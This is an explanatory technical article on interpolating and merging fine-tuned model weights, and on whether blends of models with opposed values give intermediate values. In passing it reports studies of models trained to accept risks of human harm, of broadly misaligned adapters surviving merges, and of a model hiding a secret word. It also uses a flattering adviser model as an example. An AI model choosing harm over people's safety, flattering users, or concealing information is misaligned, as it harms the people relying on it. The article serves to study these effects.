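# When Interpolating Between Fine-Tuned Weights Yields Coherent Intermediate Values

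## What it means for a blended model to have intermediate values

Weight interpolation combines two neural networks into one without further training. The networks need the same architecture, meaning the same layers with the same dimensions, so that every number in one has a counterpart in the other. Averaging each pair of numbers, in any chosen proportion, gives a new network that takes no more compute to run than either original. This is the simplest form of model merging. Researchers first validated it on image classifiers and later applied it to language models, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, estimates that merging produced roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM leaderboard of Hugging Face, a large public repository.

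Most research on merging tests whether the combined model keeps the skills of its parents. But the parents can be about equally skilled and still differ in what they favour, for instance when one refuses risky requests and the other complies. A half-and-half blend might then take a position halfway between them, or it might do something else. Here, a model's "values" are defined by its conduct, meaning what it recommends, what it refuses, and what it puts first when two goals conflict.

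### Weights, fine-tuning and the line between two models

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its output depends on its weights, often billions of numbers, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm starts from random weights and adjusts them over a huge body of general text to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting model, called the pretrained base, and adjusts its weights further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This can change how the model behaves while leaving most of its knowledge in place.

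Now let two developers fine-tune the same base towards different habits. Write θ₀ and θ₁ for the complete lists of weights of the two resulting models, the endpoints. For a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, the blend is

θ(λ) = (1−λ)θ₀ + λθ₁

A weight that is 0.20 in the first endpoint and 0.60 in the second becomes 0.30 at λ = 0.25. As λ runs from 0 to 1, the blend moves along a straight line from one endpoint to the other, in a space with one dimension for each weight.

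There is a more revealing way to write this. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the name task vector to the fine-tuned weights minus the weights of the pretrained base. They treated it as something to add or subtract at will. Subtracting the task vector of a GPT-2 model that they had trained on toxic comments, for example, cut the base model's toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8%. With τ₀ = θ₀ − θ_base and τ₁ = θ₁ − θ_base, the blend becomes

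θ(λ) = (1−λ)(θ_base + τ₀) + λ(θ_base + τ₁) = θ_base + (1−λ)τ₀ + λτ₁

The blend keeps the full base weights because the base's two shares add up to one. At λ = 0.5, the blend is the base plus half of each task vector. A weight that both training runs changed by the same amount in the same direction keeps the full change, while a weight that only one run changed keeps half. Halving a change in the weights does not necessarily halve the change in behavior.

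Many fine-tuned models exist only as adapters. The best-known kind comes from *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes the base and trains two thin matrices, A and B, for each large weight matrix it modifies; the product BA is the change to that matrix. On GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, this could reduce the number of trainable values 10,000-fold. Blending two adapters should mean averaging their products. Averaging the As and the Bs separately and multiplying afterwards gives a different model, as the appendix to *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) works out. At λ = 0.5 the change to the matrix is then

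¼B₀A₀ + ¼B₁A₁ + ¼(B₀A₁ + B₁A₀)

so half of the total weighting goes to cross terms that neither training run produced. Two groups can both report a "50% blend" of the same adapters and be talking about different models.

### The loss barrier, and what it leaves open

The crudest way for a blend to go wrong is for its loss to rise. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define the loss barrier as the largest rise on the line above the weighted average of the endpoints' own losses:

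barrier = max over λ of [ L(θ(λ)) − ( (1−λ)L(θ₀) + λL(θ₁) ) ]

Two models have linear mode connectivity if their losses are comparable and the barrier between them is close to zero. A "mode" is a low-loss solution that training can reach. The term comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020), which studied image classifiers and ignored rises in error below 2%. Its formula subtracts the plain mean of the two endpoints, and *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) still defines the barrier that way. The versions agree when the endpoints are equally good, but the plain mean can mislead when they are not. For example, if the loss rises evenly from 1.0 to 2.0, this formula gives a barrier of 0.5 even though the line has no hump.

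A barrier is measured relative to the endpoints. Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) warn in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* that when both models are poor, or differ widely in performance, the absence of a barrier does not mean the blend is good. When both endpoints perform well, a low barrier is evidence that the blend still works.

Loss is much weaker evidence about values, because it is an average over a chosen dataset that may have nothing to do with the trait in question. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B on correct answers to the same science and reasoning questions. Each copy learned from a different "teacher" model, one that had learned to accept risks of human harm in pursuit of a goal and one that had learned to avoid them. The two students looked interchangeable on exam questions held back from training, scoring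 57.9% and 56.0%. But on ManagerBench, a test in which a model running some operation must choose between its objective and people's safety, they avoided harm in 31% and 59% of scenarios, respectively. Tang and Yen then moved from the harm-avoiding student towards the harm-accepting one by adding a growing fraction of the difference between their adapters. The rate of harmful choices rose progressively, while a random change of the same size had no comparable effect.

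Measuring the loss on text that does display the trait, such as transcripts of reckless managers, creates another problem. One endpoint would predict such text well and the other badly, but the definition requires their losses to be comparable. Researchers also disagree about whether a low barrier at least implies that two models reach their answers in a similar way. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) started that dispute, and Adilova and colleagues found the evidence divided.

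### Four things a blend can do

Suppose two business advisers, one blunt and one flattering, are both good with figures. Clients keep bringing them plans for cafés whose rent is too high. The blunt adviser tells every client not to sign the lease, while the flattering one tells every client that the café will be a triumph.

When a blunt adviser model is blended with a flattering one, the result could be a graded blend or a mixture of behaviours. In a graded blend, every client hears something in between, such as "a charming idea, though the rent looks steep". In a mixture, some clients hear "don't sign" and the rest hear "a triumph". The split may depend on the plans, so that the adviser is blunt about money and flattering about décor, or it may be random, so that the same client asking twice can get opposite advice.

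A switch can be seen only by comparing several blends. At λ = 0.45 practically every client gets the blunt verdict, and at λ = 0.55 practically every client gets the flattering one. Blends between those values may give graded or mixed advice, but someone testing mixing weights in steps of 0.25 could easily miss it. In a breakdown, the blended adviser adds up the rent wrongly or loses track of what it was saying, though both original advisers could do the sum. A breakdown can also be partial and occur together with any of the other patterns.

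These differences matter to anyone using the blend. A developer who asks for "somewhat less flattery" presumably wants the tempered adviser, and would be unhappy with one who flatters without restraint but less often.

### Why an average score is not enough

To compare two blends on the same five clients, a judge scores each answer for flattery from 0 (none) to 1 (shameless).

| Blend | Marks for the five answers | Average | Answers above 0.5 |
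|---|---|---|---|
| Mild flattery everywhere | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 of 5 |
| Full flattery in two answers | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 2 of 5 |

An average of "40% flattery" describes both rows equally well, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first and 0.49 in the second. This difference can disappear if the experimenter asks each question many times and averages the repeats first. An adviser who flatters fully on a random 40% of occasions then gets about 0.4 for every client, and so appears to flatter each of them partially. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter needs the marks for single answers.

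Cut-offs can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Many studies count each answer as showing the trait or not, and report the percentage that do. With a cut-off at 0.5, a graded blend whose flattery rises gradually from 0.4 to 0.6 as λ increases would jump from 0% to 100%. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, follow a common protocol of this kind for misaligned (broadly harmful) answers. They count an answer as misaligned if a judge rates its alignment below a threshold, and they calculate the rate only from answers the judge finds coherent. This excludes gibberish, but it also means that a blend in partial breakdown can look normal unless the study reports how many answers were discarded.

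A smooth curve does not prove that a behavior is graded either. Zhou and Rodolà also studied adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activity, and measured how often one could name a secret word the other model was hiding. Along one line in weight space, its success rate rose from 9.7% to 23.7% and stayed within 1.4 percentage points of a straight line. Each answer either named the word or did not, so the steady rise came from a growing share of complete successes.

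*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports both the average and the spread for a trait that passes down a chain of models, each trained on its predecessor's output. No blending is involved, but the measurement problem is the same. After ten generations, a keyword search found the trait in 38 of 180 answers, an average of 0.211. Those answers came from only 6, 7 and 9 of the twenty prompts in the three chains, but a probe of the models' internal activity gave a positive reading on every prompt. The search results suggest that the trait is present on only some prompts, while the probe readings suggest that it is weakly present on all of them.

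### What "coherent" can require

In the weakest sense, a blend is coherent if it writes fluently and remains competent. Someone asking about values will usually want more than that, at least a trait score between the endpoints' scores. Both rows of the table meet that condition.

A stronger requirement is that the blended model behave similarly on similar prompts. Changing the client's name or rewording the plan should not change its answer from "don't sign" to "a triumph". A model that picks between its parents' values at random would fail this test, but one that consistently follows one parent on some subjects and the other on the rest could pass. The test should allow some inconsistency, since even models trained with the same aim differ in detail. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, fine-tuned a small multiple-choice model several times with the same recipe, changing only the random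 seed. Two of these runs had similar accuracy but disagreed on 9.5% of decisions, and the average of two runs disagreed with each of its parents on 5.2%. Inconsistency on that scale in a blend therefore need not come from a clash of values.

In the most demanding sense, having intermediate values requires a model's choices to be consistent with one another. An adviser might prefer the first café plan to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Each answer could be fluent, moderate in tone and stable under rewording without any set of priorities behind them. Detecting this requires linked questions that share the same options, because the inconsistency doesn't show up when answers are scored separately.

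### What to compare a blend with

The easiest standard for an intermediate value is a straight line between the endpoints. If the endpoints flatter in 10% and 90% of answers, a blend at λ = 0.25 should flatter in 30%. Real blends are often far from this line. Khan and colleagues blended their plain model halfway with each of four specialists, which should keep 50% of each specialist's added skill. The blends kept 77%, 83%, 33% and 75%, with the 33% for resisting misleading instructions planted in the text. Zhou and Rodolà got close to the straight line when they blended two adapters that both carried broad misalignment. Those blends showed 83–96% of the expected rate across the mixing weights they tried. When they blended one of those adapters equally with a harmless one, about 1% of its misalignment remained, compared with the expected share of around half.

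A second comparison is the output ensemble, which runs both endpoints on the same text and averages their predictions instead of their weights. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) note in *Model soups* that running an ensemble of k models takes k times as much compute as running a single model or a weight average. For language models, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* that sampling from the averaged probabilities is equivalent to picking one model at random for each token, with probabilities 1−λ and λ, and sampling the token from that model. The ensemble is therefore also a mixture, but it picks again at every token, so both models can contribute to the same sentence.

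The method of averaging matters too. Kiss and colleagues average logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. If only two words are possible, and the blunt adviser gives "good" a probability of 0.10 and the flattering one 0.99, averaging the probabilities equally gives 0.545, while averaging the logits equally gives a probability of about 0.77. A blended model can also do better than an ensemble. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, ensembles of the four specialists kept between 26% and 54% of the added skills, depending on how they combined the predictions, and a plain average of the weights kept 52%.

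The third standard is a model trained on a mixed objective that combines the two sets of examples, or the two goals, in the desired proportion. It comes closest to what a developer would have built on purpose, but it needs the original training data and a new training run for every proportion. It can also perform far better than a blend. In Khan and colleagues' two attempts, joint training on all the specialists' data kept 120% and 116% of the added skills.

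A model trained on mixed data need not lie on the straight line either. Tang and Yen trained students on mixtures of answers from a harm-accepting teacher and an unmodified one. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, harm avoidance was 31.0% when all the answers came from the harm-accepting teacher and 45.6% when they all came from the unmodified one. On a straight line between these values, an even mixture would give 38.3%. It actually gave 47.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result with only the unmodified teacher's answers. A blend of weights that overshot the line by the same amount would therefore match the result of training on the mixed data.

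## Why averaging weights can average behaviour, and when the mathematics stops holding

When fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models has nearly the same effect as running both and averaging their logits. A short calculus argument explains why, and it is the main theoretical reason to expect intermediate values from the averaged model. The argument holds only for small changes, and even then the answers a user reads can change in ways that don't resemble an average.

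### The favourable case and its error

Take one prompt and one candidate next token, and write f(θ) for the logit that a model with weights θ gives that token. A small change τ to the base weights shifts the logit by roughly the change in each weight times the logit's sensitivity to that weight, summed over all the weights:

f(θ_base + τ) ≈ f(θ_base) + g·τ

The list of sensitivities, g, is the gradient at the base. The first endpoint's logit is then about f(θ_base) + g·τ₀ and the second's about f(θ_base) + g·τ₁. The blend moves the base by (1−λ)τ₀ + λτ₁, so

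f(θ(λ)) ≈ f(θ_base) + (1−λ) g·τ₀ + λ g·τ₁ ≈ (1−λ) f(θ₀) + λ f(θ₁)

If one training run raises the logit of "don't" by 2 and the other lowers it by 1, the halfway blend raises it by about 0.5. The same applies to every token in the vocabulary.

The error appears even in a network with two weights, which multiplies its input by a and then by b. Both weights are 1 in the base model. One training run raises a to 1.1 and the other raises b to 1.1, so each endpoint multiplies its input by 1.1. The halfway blend multiplies it by 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025, which is off by 0.0025. If the runs had raised a and b to 3 instead, each endpoint would triple its input, but the blend would quadruple it (2 × 2). Making the weight changes 20 times larger therefore makes the error 400 times larger.

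For any smooth network, let M be the largest size that the logit's second derivative with respect to λ reaches on the line. M measures how sharply the logit curves on the way from one endpoint to the other. The standard error bound for drawing a straight line between two points on a curve then gives

| f(θ(λ)) − [(1−λ) f(θ₀) + λ f(θ₁)] | ≤ λ(1−λ)/2 · M

The factor λ(1−λ)/2 is zero at the endpoints and peaks at 1/8 at the midpoint. In the two-weight network with the large changes and an input of 1, M is 8 and the midpoint error is exactly 1. The bound also applies to the difference between two tokens' logits. If M is 4 for that difference, the midpoint can be off by up to 0.5, which is enough to turn an even choice between two answers into a 62% to 38% split.

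M grows with the square of the distance between the endpoints, so longer training and higher learning rates tend to increase it. It also grows when the runs change weights that multiply each other, as a and b do, and a deep network has many such weights. Researchers have used a quadratic approximation for models trained on different rewards, which includes this curvature but treats it as constant.

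The base does not appear in the bound. Any change made by both runs cancels out, so two models can move far from the base together and still blend well. A shared base matters because it usually leaves the endpoints close to each other.

### How well the approximation holds in practice

*Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) made the second-order argument for image classifiers and tested it on a series of networks from a single training run. Class probabilities differed by 0.126 on average between successive networks, and by 0.079 between the weight-averaged network and the ensemble. The second difference is smaller, as expected, but not negligible. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) later proved the result for averages of any number of models. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*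 (2024) extended the link between weight averaging and ensembles from the networks' outputs to their internal features.

In *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 Large with a very low learning rate, one on positive film reviews and one on negative ones. They then pushed the original model towards positive sentiment, either by adding a multiple of the difference between the two copies' weights to its weights, or by adding the same multiple of the difference between their logits to its logits. For multiples from 0 to 1, the two methods gave almost identical curves for average sentiment and for fluency.

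Along the line between the two endpoints, fluency stayed level. After the prompt "The movie was", positive words grew steadily more likely and negative ones less likely, as the first-order argument predicts for a single token. The sentiment scores for longer texts were averages, so an intermediate score could come from texts that each had intermediate sentiment or from a mix of texts that each resembled one endpoint.

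Rofin and colleagues also interpolated between the small model DistilGPT-2 and a model with the same architecture that they had pretrained separately. Every blend they tried failed at basic language modelling. The weights of these two models differed far more than DistilGPT-2's weights had changed during fine-tuning on positive reviews.

### What averaged logits do to the answers

A model's logits are the logarithms of its probabilities, apart from a constant that disappears when it converts them back. Averaging logits therefore means averaging logarithms, which gives a geometric mean. For each possible token i,

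p(i) = p₀(i)^(1−λ) · p₁(i)^λ / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a prompt has three possible one-token answers: A, B and a compromise C. The first endpoint assigns most of the probability to A, the second assigns most of it to B, and both assign 9% to C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First endpoint | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Second endpoint | 1% | 90% | 9% |
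| Averaged logits, λ = 0.25 | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Averaged logits, λ = 0.5 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| Coin toss between the models | 45.5% | 45.5% | 9% |

At the midpoint, A and B each have an unnormalised score of √(0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.095, and C has a score of √(0.09 × 0.09) = 0.09. Dividing by their sum gives C a probability of about 32%, although both endpoints gave it only 9%. A geometric mean heavily penalises an answer if either model gives it a low probability, and C is the only answer to which both models give more than 1%. If each endpoint gave the other's preferred answer 0.01% instead of 1%, and still gave C 9%, C's probability at the midpoint would be 83%.

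Even in this best case for intermediate values, with C at 32%, about two thirds of the midpoint's answers are the most likely answer of one endpoint or the other. A compromise also stays rare at the midpoint if it is very rare at both endpoints. If both endpoints give C only 0.1%, and each gives the other's most likely answer 1%, the midpoint gives C about 0.5%. If training has completely removed an answer such as "a charming idea, though the rent looks steep" from both advisers, averaging them will not produce it.

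*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) uses the same geometric mix as a target when merging adapters. It adds a trainable correction to the sum of the adapters to bring the merged model closer to that target. For two adapters with shares 1−λ and λ, the correction is proportional to λ(1−λ), the same factor as in the error bound, so it is zero at the endpoints and largest halfway. For the adapters tested, the corrected merges performed about as well as conventional ones.

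### Why a smooth change can look like a switch

When there are only two options, such as refusing and complying, the difference between their logits equals the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Under the first-order argument, the log-odds change linearly with λ, while the corresponding probability follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near 0 while the log-odds are strongly negative, rises quickly as they pass through zero, and flattens out near 1.

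Probabilities of 10% and 90% correspond to log-odds of about −2.2 and +2.2, which are 4.4 apart. If a behaviour's log-odds run evenly from −6 to +6, the rise from 10% to 90% takes up 4.4/12, or 37%, of the line. If they run from −20 to +20, it takes up 11%, from λ ≈ 0.445 to λ ≈ 0.555. In the second case, an experimenter who tests five evenly spaced blends would see an abrupt switch, even though the log-odds change evenly.

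An experimenter can't tell which of these cases applies from the endpoints' measured rates. Log-odds of −6 mean a probability of 0.25%, and −20 means about two in a billion, but in a test of 100 answers both usually look like 0%. The log-odds are informative, and the experimenter can get them from the model's token probabilities.

The turning point also doesn't have to lie in the middle. If the log-odds run from −2 to +10, the probability of the behaviour reaches 50% at λ = 0.17.

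Linear logits therefore don't produce a straight line in percentages. In the −6 to +6 case, a blend at λ = 0.25 shows the behaviour 4.7% of the time, whereas a straight line would give 25%. Linear logits could also have produced Zhou and Rodolà's result, in which an equal blend with a harmless adapter kept about 1% of the misalignment.

Generated text adds another complication because a language model conditions each token on the ones before it, so an early token can set the tone of the whole answer. Suppose the blended business adviser is equally likely to open with "Don't" or with "Congratulations". After "Congratulations", even the blunt parent would probably continue with praise, and after "Don't", even the flattering parent would probably explain the risk. The first-token probabilities are intermediate, but every finished answer is either blunt or flattering. A neutral opening, such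 as "Thanks for sending the plan", would leave room for a tempered answer.

Averaging token by token also differs from averaging over complete answers. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) combines the logits of a reference model and a preference-trained one at each token, because sampling that way is efficient. The choice of first token therefore ignores how much the two models would disagree about later tokens. A blend of weights has the same limitation, because the first-order argument concerns the next token's logits.

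### Task arithmetic

The best-known evidence that weight changes combine predictably comes from experiments with separate skills. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, for each of eight classification tasks, including car models, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite photographs. They then added task vectors to the base, scaled by a factor chosen on held-out data. Adding two task vectors with a factor of one half gives the halfway blend. Models with two added task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. With all eight, the best model kept 91.2%.

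Subtracting task vectors also worked. It cut the largest CLIP model's average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while its accuracy on ImageNet, a general test used as a control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting random vectors of the same size had little effect on either.

Their experiment on toxic text is closer to values, and it illustrates the log-odds scale. Fine-tuning raised the share of toxic output by 52 percentage points, to 57%, while subtracting the task vector lowered the base model's share by only 4 points. In log-odds, these changes are about 3.3 and 1.8. They need not match exactly, because the researchers tuned the size of the subtraction separately.

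Task vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles, and Ilharco and colleagues suspected this was why the vectors interfered so little. Higher learning rates hurt the combined models more than the individual fine-tuned ones.

If these models were close to linear in their weights, replacing each with its first-order approximation would change little. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tried this on the same eight tasks. Adding all eight task vectors to the smallest CLIP model gave an average accuracy of 71.4% with the ordinary network and 57.1% with the linear approximation. Task arithmetic therefore worked in the ordinary network even though the linear approximation was poor.

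Their alternative explanation is weight disentanglement, in which each task vector affects the outputs only for its own task's inputs. Let D₀ and D₁ be two sets of inputs that do not overlap. The weights are disentangled if

f(x; θ_base + α₀τ₀ + α₁τ₁) = f(x; θ_base + α₀τ₀) for x in D₀
f(x; θ_base + α₀τ₀ + α₁τ₁) = f(x; θ_base + α₁τ₁) for x in D₁

and the model behaves like the base on all other inputs. Nothing here requires the response to α₀ or α₁ to be linear. To measure departures from this ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues counted how often the combined model and the relevant single-task model gave different predictions. Disagreement was low near the base and increased once the scaling factors exceeded 1.

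The property seems to come from pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned the same architecture from random weights, single-task accuracy reached 48.5%, but adding the task vectors gave 5.5%, about what the untrained network scored.

Disentanglement would make the blend's behaviour depend on the subject. If one adviser learned bluntness only from examples about leases and another learned flattery only from examples about décor, their blend could be blunt about leases and flattering about décor. The blend would still include only a fraction of each task vector. If a full task vector raises the log-odds of flattery on décor from −6 to +6, and the logits respond linearly, half of it raises them to 0, and the blend flatters in half of its answers about décor.

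### Two values on the same prompt

Disentanglement cannot help when both values apply to the same prompts. If a café plan belonged to both D₀ and D₁, the definition would require the blend to give both the blunt model's output and the flattering model's. This is why Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define the property only for sets of inputs that do not overlap.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, look for its cause inside the network. They prove that, to first order, two tasks do not interfere if they depend on separate internal features, as recognising cars and recognising digits might. The condition for no interference is that the second task vector leaves the outputs on the first task's inputs unchanged:

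g(x)·τ₁ = 0 for every x in D₀

The guarantee fails when tasks share features, which Liu and colleagues say they often do. To address this, they train each task so that the columns of its weight changes are at right angles to one another, which improved several merging methods.

Opposed values, though, cannot meet this condition. A model that flatters café owners must give different answers about cafés, so its task vector must change outputs on the same prompts as the blunt model's. That interference is the flattery itself, so removing it would remove the flattery. Perpendicular task vectors can still interfere. In the two-weight network, one run changed only a and the other changed only b, so their task vectors were perpendicular, yet both changed the same output.

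Blending opposed values therefore depends on the first-order argument holding, or on some other regularity that experiments would have to establish. High scores for merging a coding model with a translation model are weak evidence about merging a cautious model with a reckless one.

### Task vectors as gradients, weight changes as shifts

Theory from 2025 and 2026 connects the blend with a model trained on a mixed objective. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, consider training in which every step uses the whole dataset. After one step with learning rate η, the task vector is exactly −η times the gradient of the loss. Applied to a blend, this gives

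θ(λ) = θ_base − η∇[(1−λ)L₀ + λL₁]

with the gradient taken at the base. That is the model which one step of training on the mixed objective would produce, so after one step the two are identical.

After further steps, the averaged weights and the jointly trained weights diverge, because each separate run computes gradients of its own loss at weights that joint training never reaches. The leading term of the difference is proportional to the curvature of the losses and to η², where η is the learning rate. For simple feed-forward networks, the proven bound on this term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

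In experiments on seven image tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that merging models after one pass through the data worked about as well as merging fully trained ones. The gradients of the first five passes also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities above 0.8 to the gradient of the first pass. The theorem does not strictly cover ordinary fine-tuning, which takes many small steps in each pass, often with the optimiser Adam.

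A second line of work translates weight changes into changes of activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, changing W by ΔW adds exactly ΔW·h to the layer's output, and half the change adds half the shift. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives when such shifts can reproduce fine-tuning in the blocks of modern language models. To first order, a shift applied after the block can account for the whole weight change, while a shift applied before it misses one term. This approximation ignores errors that grow with the square of the weight change.

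The shift ΔW·h depends on the prompt through h. Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts into one fixed vector for each behaviour, and they prove that the resulting error depends partly on how much the shift varies between prompts. This suggests that in a blend, a trait whose shift is nearly the same on every prompt should weaken everywhere together, while a trait whose shift varies could vanish on some prompts and persist on others.

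Developers can also train models to stay within the range where the approximation works. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) adds a penalty for moving away from the base model and bounds the gap between the resulting model and its linear approximation. But too strong a penalty keeps the model from learning the task well, so the fine-tuned models whose values blend most predictably may be the ones that learned those values least thoroughly.

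### When the changes are large

Only the first step of the argument, from averaged weights to averaged logits, is an approximation. If the blend's logits are the average of the endpoints' logits, the geometric mean and the log-odds curve follow exactly. The approximation fails when the updates are large, and the blend's output can then lie outside the range of the endpoints' outputs, as it did in the two-weight network.

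Wortsman and colleagues derived an estimate of how much a weight average's loss differs from that of a logit ensemble. The estimate multiplies the same factor, λ(1−λ)/2, by the sum of two competing terms. The first favours the weight average if the loss curves upwards along the line. The second always favours the ensemble, and is small only if the endpoints' logits are similar or the blend is confident in its answers. Two models with opposed values are likely to meet neither condition on prompts they answer differently. For fine-tuned image classifiers, the estimate tracked the true differences in loss well once the researchers excluded the highest learning rate, which had moved models far from the base. Ensembles did better than weight averages at high learning rates.

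Kiss and colleagues studied image classifiers that were much further apart because they started from different random weights. After reordering one network's neurons to match the other's, the researchers could interpolate between wide networks with little loss of accuracy. But the blends were not equivalent to logit ensembles, since their predicted probabilities stayed much further from those of an equal ensemble than a gradual mix of logits did.

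At λ = 0.1, a blend gave the same answer as the nearer network on an average of 9,880 of 10,000 images, and gave that network's second-ranked answer on another 111. When the blend corrected one of the nearer network's mistakes, its new answer matched the far network's in 41 cases, but it also matched an unrelated third network's in 39. Moving a tenth of the way toward the far network therefore made the nearer network's answers slightly more accurate while adding hardly any that were specific to the far network.

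## Two training runs with the same goal: what a shared starting point does

If two business-adviser models learned bluntness from the same examples, every working blend of their weights should be blunt too. Because both endpoints have the same goal, there is no intermediate value to find, and blending them can only test whether the result works or breaks down. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which need little enough compute that researchers can train them from scratch dozens of times. Averaging the weights of two runs can produce a useless model even when the runs share a goal, an architecture and all their data. Sharing the early part of training usually prevents this.

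### How late two copies must separate

Frankle and colleagues measured how much training two networks must share for interpolation between them to keep error low. They trained a network for k steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end on the same images with the same settings. Only the random order of the images and the random alterations to them differed. They then measured how far the error rose at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the finished copies' weights.

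At k = 0, the copies start from identical random weights. Interpolating between them raised the error to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest, LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits. LeNet's error rose by less than a percentage point. As k increased, the barrier shrank and eventually fell below the 2% that the researchers treated as noise.

| Network | Training images | Barrier gone if copies separate after | Share of training |
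|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 28 passes through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 passes through the data | 20% |

These figures are for test images. On the training images, ResNet-50's barrier disappeared only when the runs separated later, and Inception-v3's remained at the latest separation the researchers tried.

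Copies that separate late also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the whole pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments but trained the copies for a full-length run after every separation, restarting the learning rate schedule each time. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiments, so they depended on the state of the network at separation rather than the length of training afterwards.

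### Pretrained and random starts

Two models fine-tuned from one pretrained base are like two training runs that separate very late, except that the task usually changes when they separate. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested this case in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on photographs, clip art, quick doodles and chest X-rays, with two runs for each kind of image. For comparison, they also trained pairs of models from random weights.

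Pairs of models trained from the pretrained base generally had no barrier between them, and some blends were slightly more accurate than both endpoints. Pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers. Starting both runs from the same random weights made the barriers only slightly smaller, which agrees with Frankle and colleagues' result for k = 0.

The pretrained start also kept the endpoints closer together. On photographs, the two sets of weights were 193 apart for the fine-tuned pair and 815 apart for the pair trained from random weights. Distance cannot fully explain the barrier, though, because on chest X-rays the distances were 200 and 255, and only the pair trained from random weights had a barrier. When a run started from random weights, there was a small barrier even between its own best and final versions.

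The starting point affected the similarity of internal features much more than it affected the distances. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the X-ray networks trained from the pretrained base scored 0.82 after the first group of layers, while those trained from random weights scored 0.009. In the last group of layers, the scores were 0.16 and 0.04. Fine-tuned networks therefore seem to reuse the features of their base, especially in the early layers.

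Neyshabur and colleagues also interpolated between networks fine-tuned on different kinds of picture, such as photographs and clip art, that showed the same 345 categories of object. When both networks had started from the pretrained base, accuracy rose in the middle of the line between their weights. So a shared base can make up for differences in training data, at least when the categories stay the same.

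### Averaging many fine-tuned models

*Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* used an earlier form of this method, averaging networks saved at intervals near the end of a single training run, which improved accuracy on new images. Wortsman and colleagues extended the idea to separate runs that started from the same base model, and called the result a model soup.

"Model Soups" fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet 72 times, with the learning rate, length of training and other settings chosen at random. A uniform soup averages the weights of all 72 models. A greedy soup starts with the model that is most accurate on held-out images, then tries adding the others from most to least accurate, keeping each one only if the held-out accuracy does not fall. This procedure kept 5 of the 72 models.

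| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on five unusual test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Output ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The unusual test sets contain sketches, odd viewpoints and other images unlike the training data. Both soups gained about three points or more on these sets, and the greedy soup came close to the ensemble on all the tests while using a fraction of the compute to run. With a much larger vision model, ViT-G, the greedy soup combined 14 of 58 fine-tuned versions and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record in 2022, compared with 90.72% for the version with the best held-out accuracy.

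In experiments with pairs of models, averaging helped more when the two task vectors were closer to a right angle, and different training settings tended to produce such pairs. Soups gained less when the base model was pretrained on a smaller and less diverse set of images than CLIP's. Ensembles improved the match between confidence and accuracy, but soups did not, so a soup can equal an ensemble in accuracy and still give different probabilities.

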